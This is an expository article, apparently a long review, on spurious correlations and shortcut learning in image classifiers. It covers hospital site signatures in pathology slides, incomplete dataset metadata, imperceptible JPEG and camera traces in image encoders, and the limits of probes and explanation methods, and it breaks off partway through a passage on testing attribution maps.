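# Spurious correlations without human-readable meaning, and what metadata can reveal about them

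## Spurious correlations, tissue slides and their records

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new images. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, regardless of how it reaches them. If a feature happens to accompany a label in the examples, the program can learn to use that feature instead of the one its makers intended. People can often name the feature once they look for it, such as snow behind wolves or a copyright tag in the corner of horse pictures. But some features are invisible to people, and others are visible but people cannot name them. The leading examples come from microscope images of human tissue, because each hospital's way of preparing slides leaves traces in the images.

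Suppose a team trains a model to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes, using slides from two hospitals. One hospital mainly does preventive examinations and sends mostly healthy tissue, while the other specialises in treating breast cancer and sends mostly tumour. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, recreated this situation with Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides. They chose 1,000 small images so that 98% of the healthy ones came from hospital A and 98% of the cancerous ones from hospital B, and trained a standard network on 800 of them. The network's accuracy was 99.0% on the 200 images held back for validation. On a test set of 6,800 images, with the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis in equal numbers, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst of the four groups.

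A program that recognised the hospital and ignored the tissue would score 98% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the network was close to doing that. The validation set was unlikely to reveal the fault because it held 196 images of the two common combinations and only two of each rare one. The network misclassified both images of one rare combination, but its overall error rate was only 1%. Any test set drawn at random from the same pool has this weakness, since its images carry the same correlation.

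A *spurious correlation* is an association between an image feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. It becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model relies on it for its predictions. A model *relies* on a signal if changing that signal, while holding everything else fixed, changes the model's predictions. Using a shortcut is also called *Clever Hans* behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading its questioners' faces.

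A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, defines spurious correlations slightly differently. It calls a correlation spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, so water behind a waterbird counts even if waterbirds never leave the water. The survey also separates correlations that already exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. A spurious correlation can be real, as with the specialist hospital, which does see more cancer. But the model goes wrong at a third hospital, where the same colours don't indicate a higher rate of cancer.

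The term *confounder* causes the most confusion. In its causal sense it means a common cause of two things, and the survey recommends keeping it for that, but much of the machine-learning literature, including Delzer and Bender, uses it for the shortcut feature itself. In the hospital case, the look of the slide can predict the label with or without a common cause. If patients who have already tested positive go to the specialist, disease affects which hospital they attend, and the hospital affects how the slide looks, which is a chain with no common cause. If a hospital changed its stain in the same year that it opened a screening clinic, the year would be a confounder in the causal sense.

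The example deserves some caution, because a person could have named this particular signal. Images from hospital A had a pink cast and images from B a more purple one. The 98% link was also artificial. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that supplies the usual version of Camelyon17 cut into small tiles, has equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles at each hospital, so anyone who wants a link must create it by leaving tiles out.

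Accuracy can fall at new hospitals even when the hospital and the label are not linked in the training data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a network that reached 96.6% on held-back tiles from its training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. The labels were balanced within each training hospital, so the fall must have some other cause, such as unfamiliar colours. Individual slides can still be mostly tumour or mostly normal, so the network could still have used slide-specific features as a shortcut. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model was recognising hospitals.

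Varying the correlation in the training data while keeping the test fixed gives better evidence. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, did this with six pathology foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many slides whose output vectors other people reuse for many tasks. They measured the link between hospital and label with Cramér's V. For two hospitals and two classes, V = √(χ²/M), where M is the number of training slides and χ² measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if hospital and label were independent. V is 0 when the hospital carries no information about the label and 1 when it fully determines the label; for Delzer and Bender's split, V is 0.96. Carretero and colleagues trained classifiers at five levels of V, with the number of slides fixed and V at 0 in every test set. Accuracy fell as V rose, steeply in most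 configurations, though two models trained on text as well as images lost little accuracy on one breast-cancer set.

### From patient to file

All of these experiments depend on a record of which hospital each slide came from. This record is an example of *metadata*, which are recorded facts about how, where, when and from whom an image was obtained, as distinct from the image and its label. Following a slide through the laboratory shows many other facts that could have left a trace in the image.

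Tissue loses its blood supply when a surgeon removes it, and it begins to break down. *Pre-Analytical Variables in Digestive Cancer Pathology*, a study of 72 samples, found swollen cells and disordered tissue when more than 24 hours passed before fixation. Degradation at 24 hours was 50% in pancreas and 30% in colon. Pathology laboratories rarely track the time points needed to calculate this delay, according to *Real‐life data from standardized preanalytical coding (SPREC) in tissue biobanking*.

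The laboratory then freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin to halt the decay, and each method leaves its own artefacts. *Recommendations for streamlining precision medicine in breast cancer care in Latin America* gives the recommended time in formalin for breast cancer as 6 to 72 hours, so two laboratories can both follow the guideline and differ by a factor of twelve. The strength, acidity and buffering of the fixative also vary, and some smaller hospitals mix their own. Records normally show whether a sample was frozen or fixed, but laboratories rarely track how long it spent in the fixative.

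Fixed tissue goes into a block of paraffin wax, from which a technician cuts thin sections that can vary in thickness. Record-keeping improves at about this point. *A New Paradigm for Tissue Diagnostics* describes software that tracks samples and organises the stains for each case, and notes that much less effort has gone into the steps between the patient's admission and the embedding of the tissue in wax.

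Laboratories usually stain the section with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, point out that the recipe and the time in each dye change the result. A laboratory's system will normally show that a slide had H&E, but a list of ordered stains does not include the batch of dye. The technician then mounts the section under a cover slip, and the slide starts to age. Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, expect slow decay of tissue and dye, and more abrupt changes whenever a laboratory adopts a new staining protocol.

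A scanner turns the glass slide into a *whole-slide image*, a very large digital scan that researchers usually cut into small tiles before giving it to a model. Optics, colour calibration and resolution differ between scanners, and compression discards some detail. The file's header may hold the scanner's make and model, and a date. Header entries may also be wrong. The documentation of OpenSlide, a widely used library for reading such files, describes the magnification entry as "Often inaccurate; sometimes missing."

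Storage adds little to the image itself, but it makes the problem of records considerably worse. Information about handling and staining stays in the laboratory's own system, so that context is lost once the image file leaves the laboratory. Clunie (2017) described the link between that system and the image as fragile because it consists only of a file name or slide identifier.

*Batch effects* are differences between groups of samples that come from processing rather than biology. A slide's *site signature* is the combination of traces that lets a model tell where the slide came from. It can include both batch effects and differences between patients, since hospitals treat different patients. Schmitt and colleagues advise balancing every known batch variable between the classes before training, but concede that nobody can balance them all. Their advice also can't be applied to variables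 that nobody recorded.

### What the public collections record

Much of the research uses two collections. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is an American project with more than 20,000 slide images from 24 tumour types. Camelyon17 comes from five Dutch centres. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe how they assembled Camelyon17 and its predecessor, Camelyon16.

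TCGA encodes basic facts about a sample in its identifier. *TCGA Barcode*, from the Genomic Data Commons, which distributes the data, explains how to read one. In TCGA-02-0001-01C-01-TS1, the 02 stands for brain-tumour samples from the MD Anderson cancer centre, 0001 for the first participant, 01 for a solid tumour, C for the third vial, the next 01 for the first portion of that vial, and TS1 for a slide from the top. The identifier therefore includes the hospital, but in a code that combines site and disease.

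| Fact | TCGA (barcode or slide file) | Camelyon17 (labels or dataset paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | code in the barcode | given for every slide |
| Frozen or fixed | readable from the slide identifier | no description |
| Fixation time | no place in the barcode | no description |
| Stain batch | no place in the barcode | no description |
| Scanner | at best in the file header | one model per hospital |
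| Slide age | at best a scan date in the header | 2006–2016 for the collection as a whole |

Fixation time is probably missing because few laboratories ever recorded it. The same may be true of stain batch. TCGA's tables do contain a "batch number", but according to Seven Bridges' *TCGA GRCh38 metadata*, it refers to a set of analytes (the extracts sent for molecular analysis), not a batch of stain.

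Other details disappear as the data pass from one distributor to the next. According to ISB-CGC's *ETL Biospecimen*, a cloud copy of the TCGA sample records keeps only selected fields, averages values that were originally recorded for each slide, and drops samples marked as formalin-fixed and paraffin-embedded. Less is lost with Camelyon17, whose tile version includes the slide number and hospital, but users have to go back to the paper by Litjens and colleagues to find the scanner.

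Redistribution can also add information that nobody observed. Imaging Data Commons' *idc-wsi-conversion* (2022), the software behind another large public archive, assigns the first date it finds in the file header to all of a patient's slides, or the current date if it finds none. A study date in that archive may therefore be the date of the conversion. For slides from a lung-screening trial, the archive's staff had no information on preparation, so they assumed formalin fixation and H&E staining, and the finished files list both as ordinary processing steps.

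How much information was removed from the records to protect privacy is harder to judge. Imaging Data Commons accepts only images that other approved centres have already de-identified, so any removal of dates happened before it received them. TCGA's sample records give the time to procurement in days, a choice usually made to protect patients, although a calendar date would be more useful for studying the age of slides.

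Camelyon17 also has an overlap between hospital and scanner that more metadata would not remove. Slides from three of its centres (Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate) were all scanned on one scanner at Radboud, so a researcher can compare these hospitals with the scanner held constant. The other two centres, Utrecht and LabPON, each used a different scanner model that no other centre used, so for their slides, knowing both hospital and scanner adds nothing to knowing one. The years of the operations also varied between centres. Litjens and colleagues write that this did not affect the data's distribution or quality, but outsiders cannot check this without a year for each slide.

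The raw slides also had a link between hospital and label. In the training part of Camelyon17, 25 of Utrecht's 100 slides contain metastases, while Radboud and Rijnstate each have 40 of 100. This link is far weaker than the one Delzer and Bender built, and it arose even though the organisers had selected slides by type of metastasis.

Both collections therefore offer *partial metadata*, records that cover some of the ways in which the images differ and leave others out.

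### Probes and explanation tools

Researchers have several tools for finding what a model has picked up from an image. An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores how much each region contributed to a prediction. Clustering sorts thousands of these maps into groups, in the hope that each group corresponds to one way of reaching an answer. A *counterfactual image* is an image altered just enough to change the model's prediction. A *concept activation vector* is a direction in the model's internal space that represents a concept, and researchers can measure how strongly the output responds to changes along it. Most of these tools need a person to recognise what they find, which is a serious handicap when the signal has no human-readable meaning.

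A *probe* avoids that handicap. It is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers the model computes from an image on the way to its answer. If a probe can identify the hospital from those vectors, they contain information about the hospital, even if no one can point to it in the image. The probe does not show whether the model's prediction depends on that information.

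The usual score for a probe, and for many other classifiers, is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is more useful than accuracy when one class is rare. About 95% of the tiles in a Camelyon17 slide are free of tumour, according to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), so a program that labels every tile normal is right 95% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5. When Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which hospital a TCGA slide came from, the average AUROC was above 0.96 in each of the six cancers they tried.

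A probe, however, needs labels for the property it is meant to detect. Researchers can train one for the hospital, which is on record, and for the scanner if that was recorded too. They can't train one for a stain batch that no laboratory wrote down, even though the batch may have affected the colour of every tile and may be part of what a "hospital" probe detects. What can researchers establish about the signal a model uses when the records are incomplete?

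## Signals that people cannot see or name

Records matter more when people can't find a signal by looking. If a hospital printed its name in the corner of every slide, anyone could see it without a database, so a missing record would do little harm. Two tests can establish whether people can find a signal by looking.

A signal passes the *seeing test* if a person can tell images with the signal from otherwise identical images without it more often than by guessing. It passes the *naming test* if a person who has studied the images can describe the difference well enough for someone else to sort new images by that description. People will usually offer some description, so almost any signal would pass the naming test if the description didn't have to work for sorting. A *non-semantic signal* is one that a model can detect but that fails at least one of these tests.

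| Signal | Can a person see it? | Can a person say what it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital watermark | yes | yes |
| Faint colour cast | usually side by side, often not in a single image | yes, once seen |
| Background blur | yes, unless very slight | yes |
| JPEG quality | at low settings, hardly at high ones | at low settings (blocks and smears) |
| Camera model | rarely | rarely, beyond the name of the camera |

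The pink and purple casts of slides from Delzer and Bender's two hospitals are easy to tell apart side by side, but someone who had only seen one hospital's slides would have nothing to compare them with. People can see and name background blur, yet they often overlook it because they are looking at the subject. Even when people could find a signal, it is quite possible that nobody has found it.

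JPEG is a common image format that saves space by discarding fine detail, and its quality setting controls how much. *SUR-FeatNet* (2020) describes viewing tests with 150 participants and 50 source images, in which people could distinguish only five to seven levels of distortion. Differences between settings above 70 are largely imperceptible, according to *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025). In the pilot for *Large scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference*, however, people adjusted the compression with a slider while the image flickered between its original and compressed versions, and they were twice as sensitive as in the standard side-by-side comparison. Whether people can see compression therefore depends on the viewing conditions, and in ordinary work they have no uncompressed original for comparison.

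In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) asked 20 researchers which of three huge web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from, and let them browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. The participants averaged 45.4%, where guessing gives 33.3%. A neural network reached 84.7%, and one with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Participants mentioned white backgrounds for DataComp, people and scenery for YFCC, and cartoons for both CC and DataComp, but these descriptions got them only 12 points above guessing. Liu and He concluded that the concrete forms of the difference between the collections "remain largely unclear".

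### A cause with a name and a trace without one

Liu and He suspected that file processing had left traces in the images, so they blurred the images, added noise or cut the resolution before training. Accuracy fell, but never below 68%, and they concluded that such traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, where they note that the collections differ in the original size of their images. A network receives every image at 224 × 224 pixels, but shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces from enlarging a small one.

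To separate size from content, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated artificial textures that depicted nothing and gave them to networks trained on the real photographs. When 1,000 textures were made at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the three networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. The researchers also shrank each photograph to 224 × 224, enlarged it again and subtracted one version from the other, which left only the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained on this lost detail identified the collection 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the photographs.

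The texture experiment is the more convincing of the two. The remainders still contain some content (the outlines of objects), because resizing loses most detail at edges. It is also doubtful that size explains everything. Saleknia and Sabokrou represented the photographs as vectors from DINOv2, a network whose training discourages sensitivity to image size. When they sorted the vectors into three groups without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached 67%. Either some difference in content remains, or the DINOv2 vectors still reflect size.

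If an image's original size explains most of the signal, then the cause has a name, and anyone with the original file can look up the size. But the trace it leaves in the resized image still has no name that would help a person looking at that image. The same is true of a slide scanner. A laboratory can say exactly which scanner it used, but while the word "scanner" names the cause, it covers several differences at once and doesn't describe any pattern in the pixels.

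Engineers know how JPEG works, so they can describe its trace mathematically, which a person looking at the image cannot do. The format compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) explains that software can detect the grid of blocks and estimate the compression from the pixels alone. Software can also find the periodic correlations between pixels that resizing leaves. Being able to describe the grid does not establish that a particular network uses it, since compression changes other things too.

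### Non-semantic and spurious

Whether a signal is non-semantic depends on who is looking, and whether it is spurious depends on where the model will be used, so all four combinations are possible, including a signal that nobody can see but that remains reliable wherever the model is used. A cat's ears are visible, nameable and present on cats in any setting. Snow behind wolves is also easy to name, but it is spurious if the model will also be used on photographs of wolves in summer. A compression setting that happens to accompany one class of photograph in one collection is both non-semantic and spurious, as are many of the hospital traces in tissue slides.

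In the remaining case, people cannot read the signal, but it belongs to the thing itself. For example, a disease might always cause a change in cells that no pathologist has learned to recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws this distinction for ordinary photographs, separating small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are linked to meaningful ones from dataset artefacts that are independent of anything meaningful. Removing everything people cannot see would remove both kinds of pattern.

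### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

The best-known evidence that ordinary photographs contain such patterns comes from *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's prediction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations change patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as glitches.

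Ilyas and colleagues define features for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ above 0. It is *robustly useful* if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still positive when an adversary picks the worst permitted alteration δ for each image. Suppose the average of y·f(x) is 0.3 and a permitted alteration can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 on every image. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature helps classify the original images but favors the wrong label, on average, after the alterations. They call this a useful, non-robust feature.

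They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on the altered set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

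The new network was right 63.3% of the time when the false labels were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

The lower figures are more important. With random labels, the alterations might have added faint copies of visible features such as ears, and Gabriel Goh, commenting on the paper, showed that some of this does occur. Such copies cannot explain the results under the fixed rule, because everything visible in the training images points to the wrong class. A network that had learned from the shape of dogs would call every dog a cat, so the actual network could reach 43.7% only by learning from the alterations.

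The definition concerns fragility, which is not quite the same as invisibility, but the alterations in this experiment were nearly impossible to see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment, offers two possible reasons why people fail to recognise the features. Human perception may not be acute enough, which would be a failure of seeing, or people may be unable to grasp a pattern that is spread across the whole image, which is closer to a failure of naming.

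The experiment does not rule out spurious correlation, because its test photographs came from the same collection as its training photographs. A network that relied on an artefact of how people assembled CIFAR-10 would have scored just as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a further reason for doubt in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built images containing only non-robust features and trained networks on them by several methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection, ordinary training with labels kept 65% of the accuracy it reached on natural images. Contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, kept 7%. With robust features, the two methods kept 88% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. They extracted these features from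 networks trained with labels, but that does not seem to explain the result, because the robust features came from such networks too and transferred well.

Not all adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for alterations that exploit a blind spot in one network without changing any predictive feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, had already accepted that such cases exist and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. Their narrower claim has held up. Photographs contain patterns that people don't perceive, and these patterns alone are enough to classify new photographs from the same source far better than chance.

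### What image encoders retain about files and cameras

Non-robust features are hard to study because nobody knows what causes them. Compression and camera settings are easier to study, since a researcher can set them or read them from the file. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 *encoders* in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). Encoders are pretrained networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use. Some of the 47 learned from labelled images, some from unlabelled images, and some, including the widely used CLIP, from matching images with captions.

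To test whether encoders retain traces of image processing, researchers altered ImageNet photographs in known ways and trained linear probes to predict the setting used from the encoder's vector. They used six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, with colour stored at full or reduced resolution), three strengths of sharpening, three amounts of resizing and four methods of interpolation, which calculates the new pixels during resizing. Each training photograph received a random setting, so its content could not help predict the setting. For some caption-trained encoders, the probes were more than 80% accurate on JPEG, sharpening and resizing, where guessing gives 17%, 33% and 33%. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, and encoders trained without labels generally retained the least information about processing.

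Ramos and colleagues did not run their own viewing test. Their JPEG settings are all in the range where people see little difference, but a person might well notice the strongest sharpening.

Camera settings are harder to test, because they can't be changed after a photograph is taken and they correlate with its content. People photograph birds with long lenses, so a probe could guess the lens by recognising the bird. The researchers therefore collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 photographs with the camera settings recorded in each file, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. They also masked the central 95% of every picture, leaving a thin frame in which the encoders could no longer recognise objects. Probes still beat guessing. When they had to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine options, accuracy exceeded 20% for every caption-trained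 encoder and 30% for some, against 11% for guessing. This signal is weak, but the probes had only a small part of each picture to use. Accuracy was higher without the mask, probably because content then helped.

The probes show that the information is present. To test whether it interferes with recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which labels a new image by a vote among the reference images with the most similar vectors. Suppose the new image is a heron saved at quality 75. In the same-label test, the reference herons also have quality 75 and all other reference images have quality 95. In the different-label test, the reference herons have quality 95 and all other reference images have quality 75. If the vectors reflected only content, accuracy would be equal in both tests.

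For many encoders, accuracy rose when the reference images with the right answer shared the new image's processing setting, and fell when those with wrong answers did. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Caption-trained encoders were again the most affected. Both tests are artificial, since they need a specially processed reference set for every new image. But a conventional robustness check, in which all the reference images have one setting and the new image has another, would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy in that case was only slightly below normal, presumably because the mismatch counted against right and wrong answers alike.

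They ran a similar test with cameras. PairCams contains 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoders had to find a photograph's partner among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. One that was nearly perfect in the easier condition could fall below 85% in the harder one, because it ranked a different scene from the same type of camera above the matching scene.

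### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues were not certain why encoders retain these traces. They suspected a lack of *augmentation*, the practice of randomly altering training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Retraining a caption-based encoder with random colour changes and blur reduced the traces, but some encoders retained comparatively little about JPEG without heavy augmentation.

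Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested a different explanation, that the settings correlate with the content of the training images, so that the traces help the network to predict the label. They measured this correlation with Cramér's V, the statistic that Carretero and colleagues used for hospitals and diagnoses. For tables larger than two by two, the general formula is

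V = √( χ² / (M·(m − 1)) ),

where M is the number of images and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. To compute χ², one takes each cell of the table, squares the difference between its actual count and the count expected if class and setting were unrelated, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. With two rows and two columns, m − 1 is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

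V between JPEG setting and class was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. Both values are small, and part of each is probably noise. Even when two variables are unrelated, V in a finite sample is roughly √((L − 1)/M), where L is the larger number of categories and M is the number of images. This gives about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Subtracting the squares of these from the squares of the measured values, then taking square roots, leaves about 0.038 and 0.055, so the link is still stronger in ImageNet-21k. Across four network designs, networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also consistently more sensitive to the traces. The stronger link may not be the reason, because the two collections differ in many other ways and the training procedures differed slightly.

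The controlled experiment is better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two ways of storing colour to define 22 compression labels, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's label with probability p and a random label otherwise. Here V is approximately p. If the 22 labels are equally common, a class's own label applies to a share p + (1 − p)/22 of its images, and each other label applies to a share (1 − p)/22. Comparing these shares with 1/22 gives χ²/M = 21p². Dividing by m − 1 = 21 and taking the square root gives V = p.

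At p = 0, a probe could barely recover the JPEG setting from the trained network. As p rose, the probe improved and the gap between the same-label and different-label tests widened. With strong correlations, the network got worse at recognizing ordinary test images but better at recognizing test images recompressed by the same rule as the training set, as expected if it had learned a shortcut. The pattern held for three network designs and in a version of the experiment that used resizing instead of compression.

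The correlation also changed the network internally. In a network trained on normal ImageNet, probes recovered the JPEG setting well from the early and middle layers but less well from the deeper ones, so the network was discarding the information as it processed the image. When the training data contained a strong correlation, the deeper layers kept that information.

To study camera settings, the researchers used Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, about 40 million of which retain camera metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, in which V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which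 raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet because the categories are so different. Camera type interfered most with encoders trained on the subset with the strongest link, and these encoders were also the worst at recognising objects. The probe results were less clear. Filtering also changes which pictures a subset contains, although topics common in one subset were generally common in the others.

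One result from Stojnić and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and saved all the images at the same high JPEG quality, so compression settings could not correlate with class. The networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces the traces in its own training images, including their correlations with content. They may be right, but some sensitivity could also arise without any correlation.

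### Whether "the JPEG signal" is one feature

In the controlled experiment, only compression was linked to the classes. As that link grew stronger, probes also became better at recovering the amount of resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture, so greater sensitivity to compression also brought greater sensitivity to these other traces.

The reverse happened when Stojnić and colleagues tried to remove the sensitivity. They added a linear layer on top of a finished encoder and trained it to change the vectors so that a probe could not recover the JPEG setting, while keeping the vectors close to the originals. They used only compression labels to train the layer. They compared this method with adding colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur during training. The table gives their results, in per cent, for one network trained on ImageNet. The gaps, in percentage points, measure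 interference with recognition.

| Measure | Original | Augmentation | JPEG layer | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: JPEG setting | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 16.7 |
| Probe: resizing | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Probe: manufacturer | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| Probe: aperture | 11.9 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| Gap from JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
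| Gap from resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Gap from camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | – |
| Object recognition | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 | – |

The JPEG layer lowered recognition accuracy by one point and reduced every other number in its column. Measured by how far each probe scored above chance, it removed about 30% of the information on JPEG, 24% on resizing and 35% on the manufacturer. The layer was built to remove the JPEG trace, but it removed a slightly larger share of the manufacturer information. It removed only 8% of the information on aperture, and none of the traces disappeared.

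Suppressing compression information also weakened the manufacturer signal, which should not have happened if the network represented compression separately. Stojnić and colleagues infer that networks exploit a broad class of low-level traces rather than learning a separate feature for each setting. By contrast, earlier work on visible shortcuts, such as the watermarks that often appear in web images of cardboard boxes, found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened others.

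The carry-over has at least two other possible explanations. Compression and resizing both remove fine detail, so their traces may already overlap in the image before any network processes it. The layer may also have weakened low-level information in general. Under any of these explanations, a probe trained to recover a file's JPEG quality setting may be using traces that other steps in an image's history also leave.

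## What explanation methods can and cannot say about such signals

A probe can only test for a property that someone has already labelled. Explanation methods start from the model's predictions, so they seem better suited to a signal that nobody recorded, but a person usually still has to interpret the result.

### Places, concepts and influential examples

The simplest attribution map is the gradient. For each pixel, it measures how much the model's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but discards negative contributions on the way back through the network. Layer-wise relevance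 propagation divides the model's score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share.

Suppose a model's cancer score for a tile is simply its pinkness, measured as red minus green averaged over all the pixels. The plain gradient map is then uniform. Integrated gradients with a black starting image gives each pixel a value proportional to its own pinkness. That map highlights the pink tissue and leaves the white glass blank, so a pathologist could easily conclude that the model was analyzing the tissue.

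Both maps are correct, but a heatmap shows only a location, not which property mattered there. *DiffEx* (2025) makes the same point about activation maps, which mark important regions without identifying whether shape, colour or size was responsible. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to colour profile or scale, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

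Concept scores don't depend on place, so they can handle a colour cast as easily as a tag in the corner. A researcher collects images with and without the concept and finds the direction v that separates their internal vectors at some layer. If a is an image's vector at that layer and g is the rest of the network, the sensitivity to the concept is

S = ∇g(a) · v,

the rate at which the class score changes as the vector moves in the direction of the concept. The researcher must therefore have the concept before the test begins. A hospital can serve as a concept if someone recorded the hospitals, although the score would not reveal what in the image makes them differ. An unrecorded stain batch is out of reach, as it is for a probe.

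The example images should also share a diagnosis. Delzer and Bender point out that otherwise the direction v mixes the hospital with the disease. In their Camelyon17 training set, each rare combination of hospital and diagnosis had only eight tiles, so even with perfect records the estimate of v used very few images.

A third family ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. The exact way to measure influence would be to retrain the model without a given training image and see how the error on the test image changed. Influence functions approximate this with

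I = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters and H describes how the training error curves around the trained model. For a hospital signal, the top of the ranking might consist of tiles from the same hospital as the test tile. A viewer would see a row of similar-looking tissue. Someone with the hospital records could count the hospitals in the list, but would have to start from a rare combination, because nearly all the cancerous tiles come from one hospital anyway.

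### A test with planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three families on models with known faults. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They created each fault by adding a signal to the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They call the blur "non-visible", although people can usually see it.

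They confirmed each fault with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score tests reliance directly, but computing it requires someone who can add the signal to images.

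For attribution maps, they measured reliability in three ways, each time comparing two maps by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look:

- The *known-signal measure* compares the spurious model's map, for an image with the signal, with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the spurious and normal models' maps for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user who has only clean images would notice nothing unusual.
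- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' maps for an image with the signal. A high value is again bad, because the signal then attracts similar attention in both maps. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

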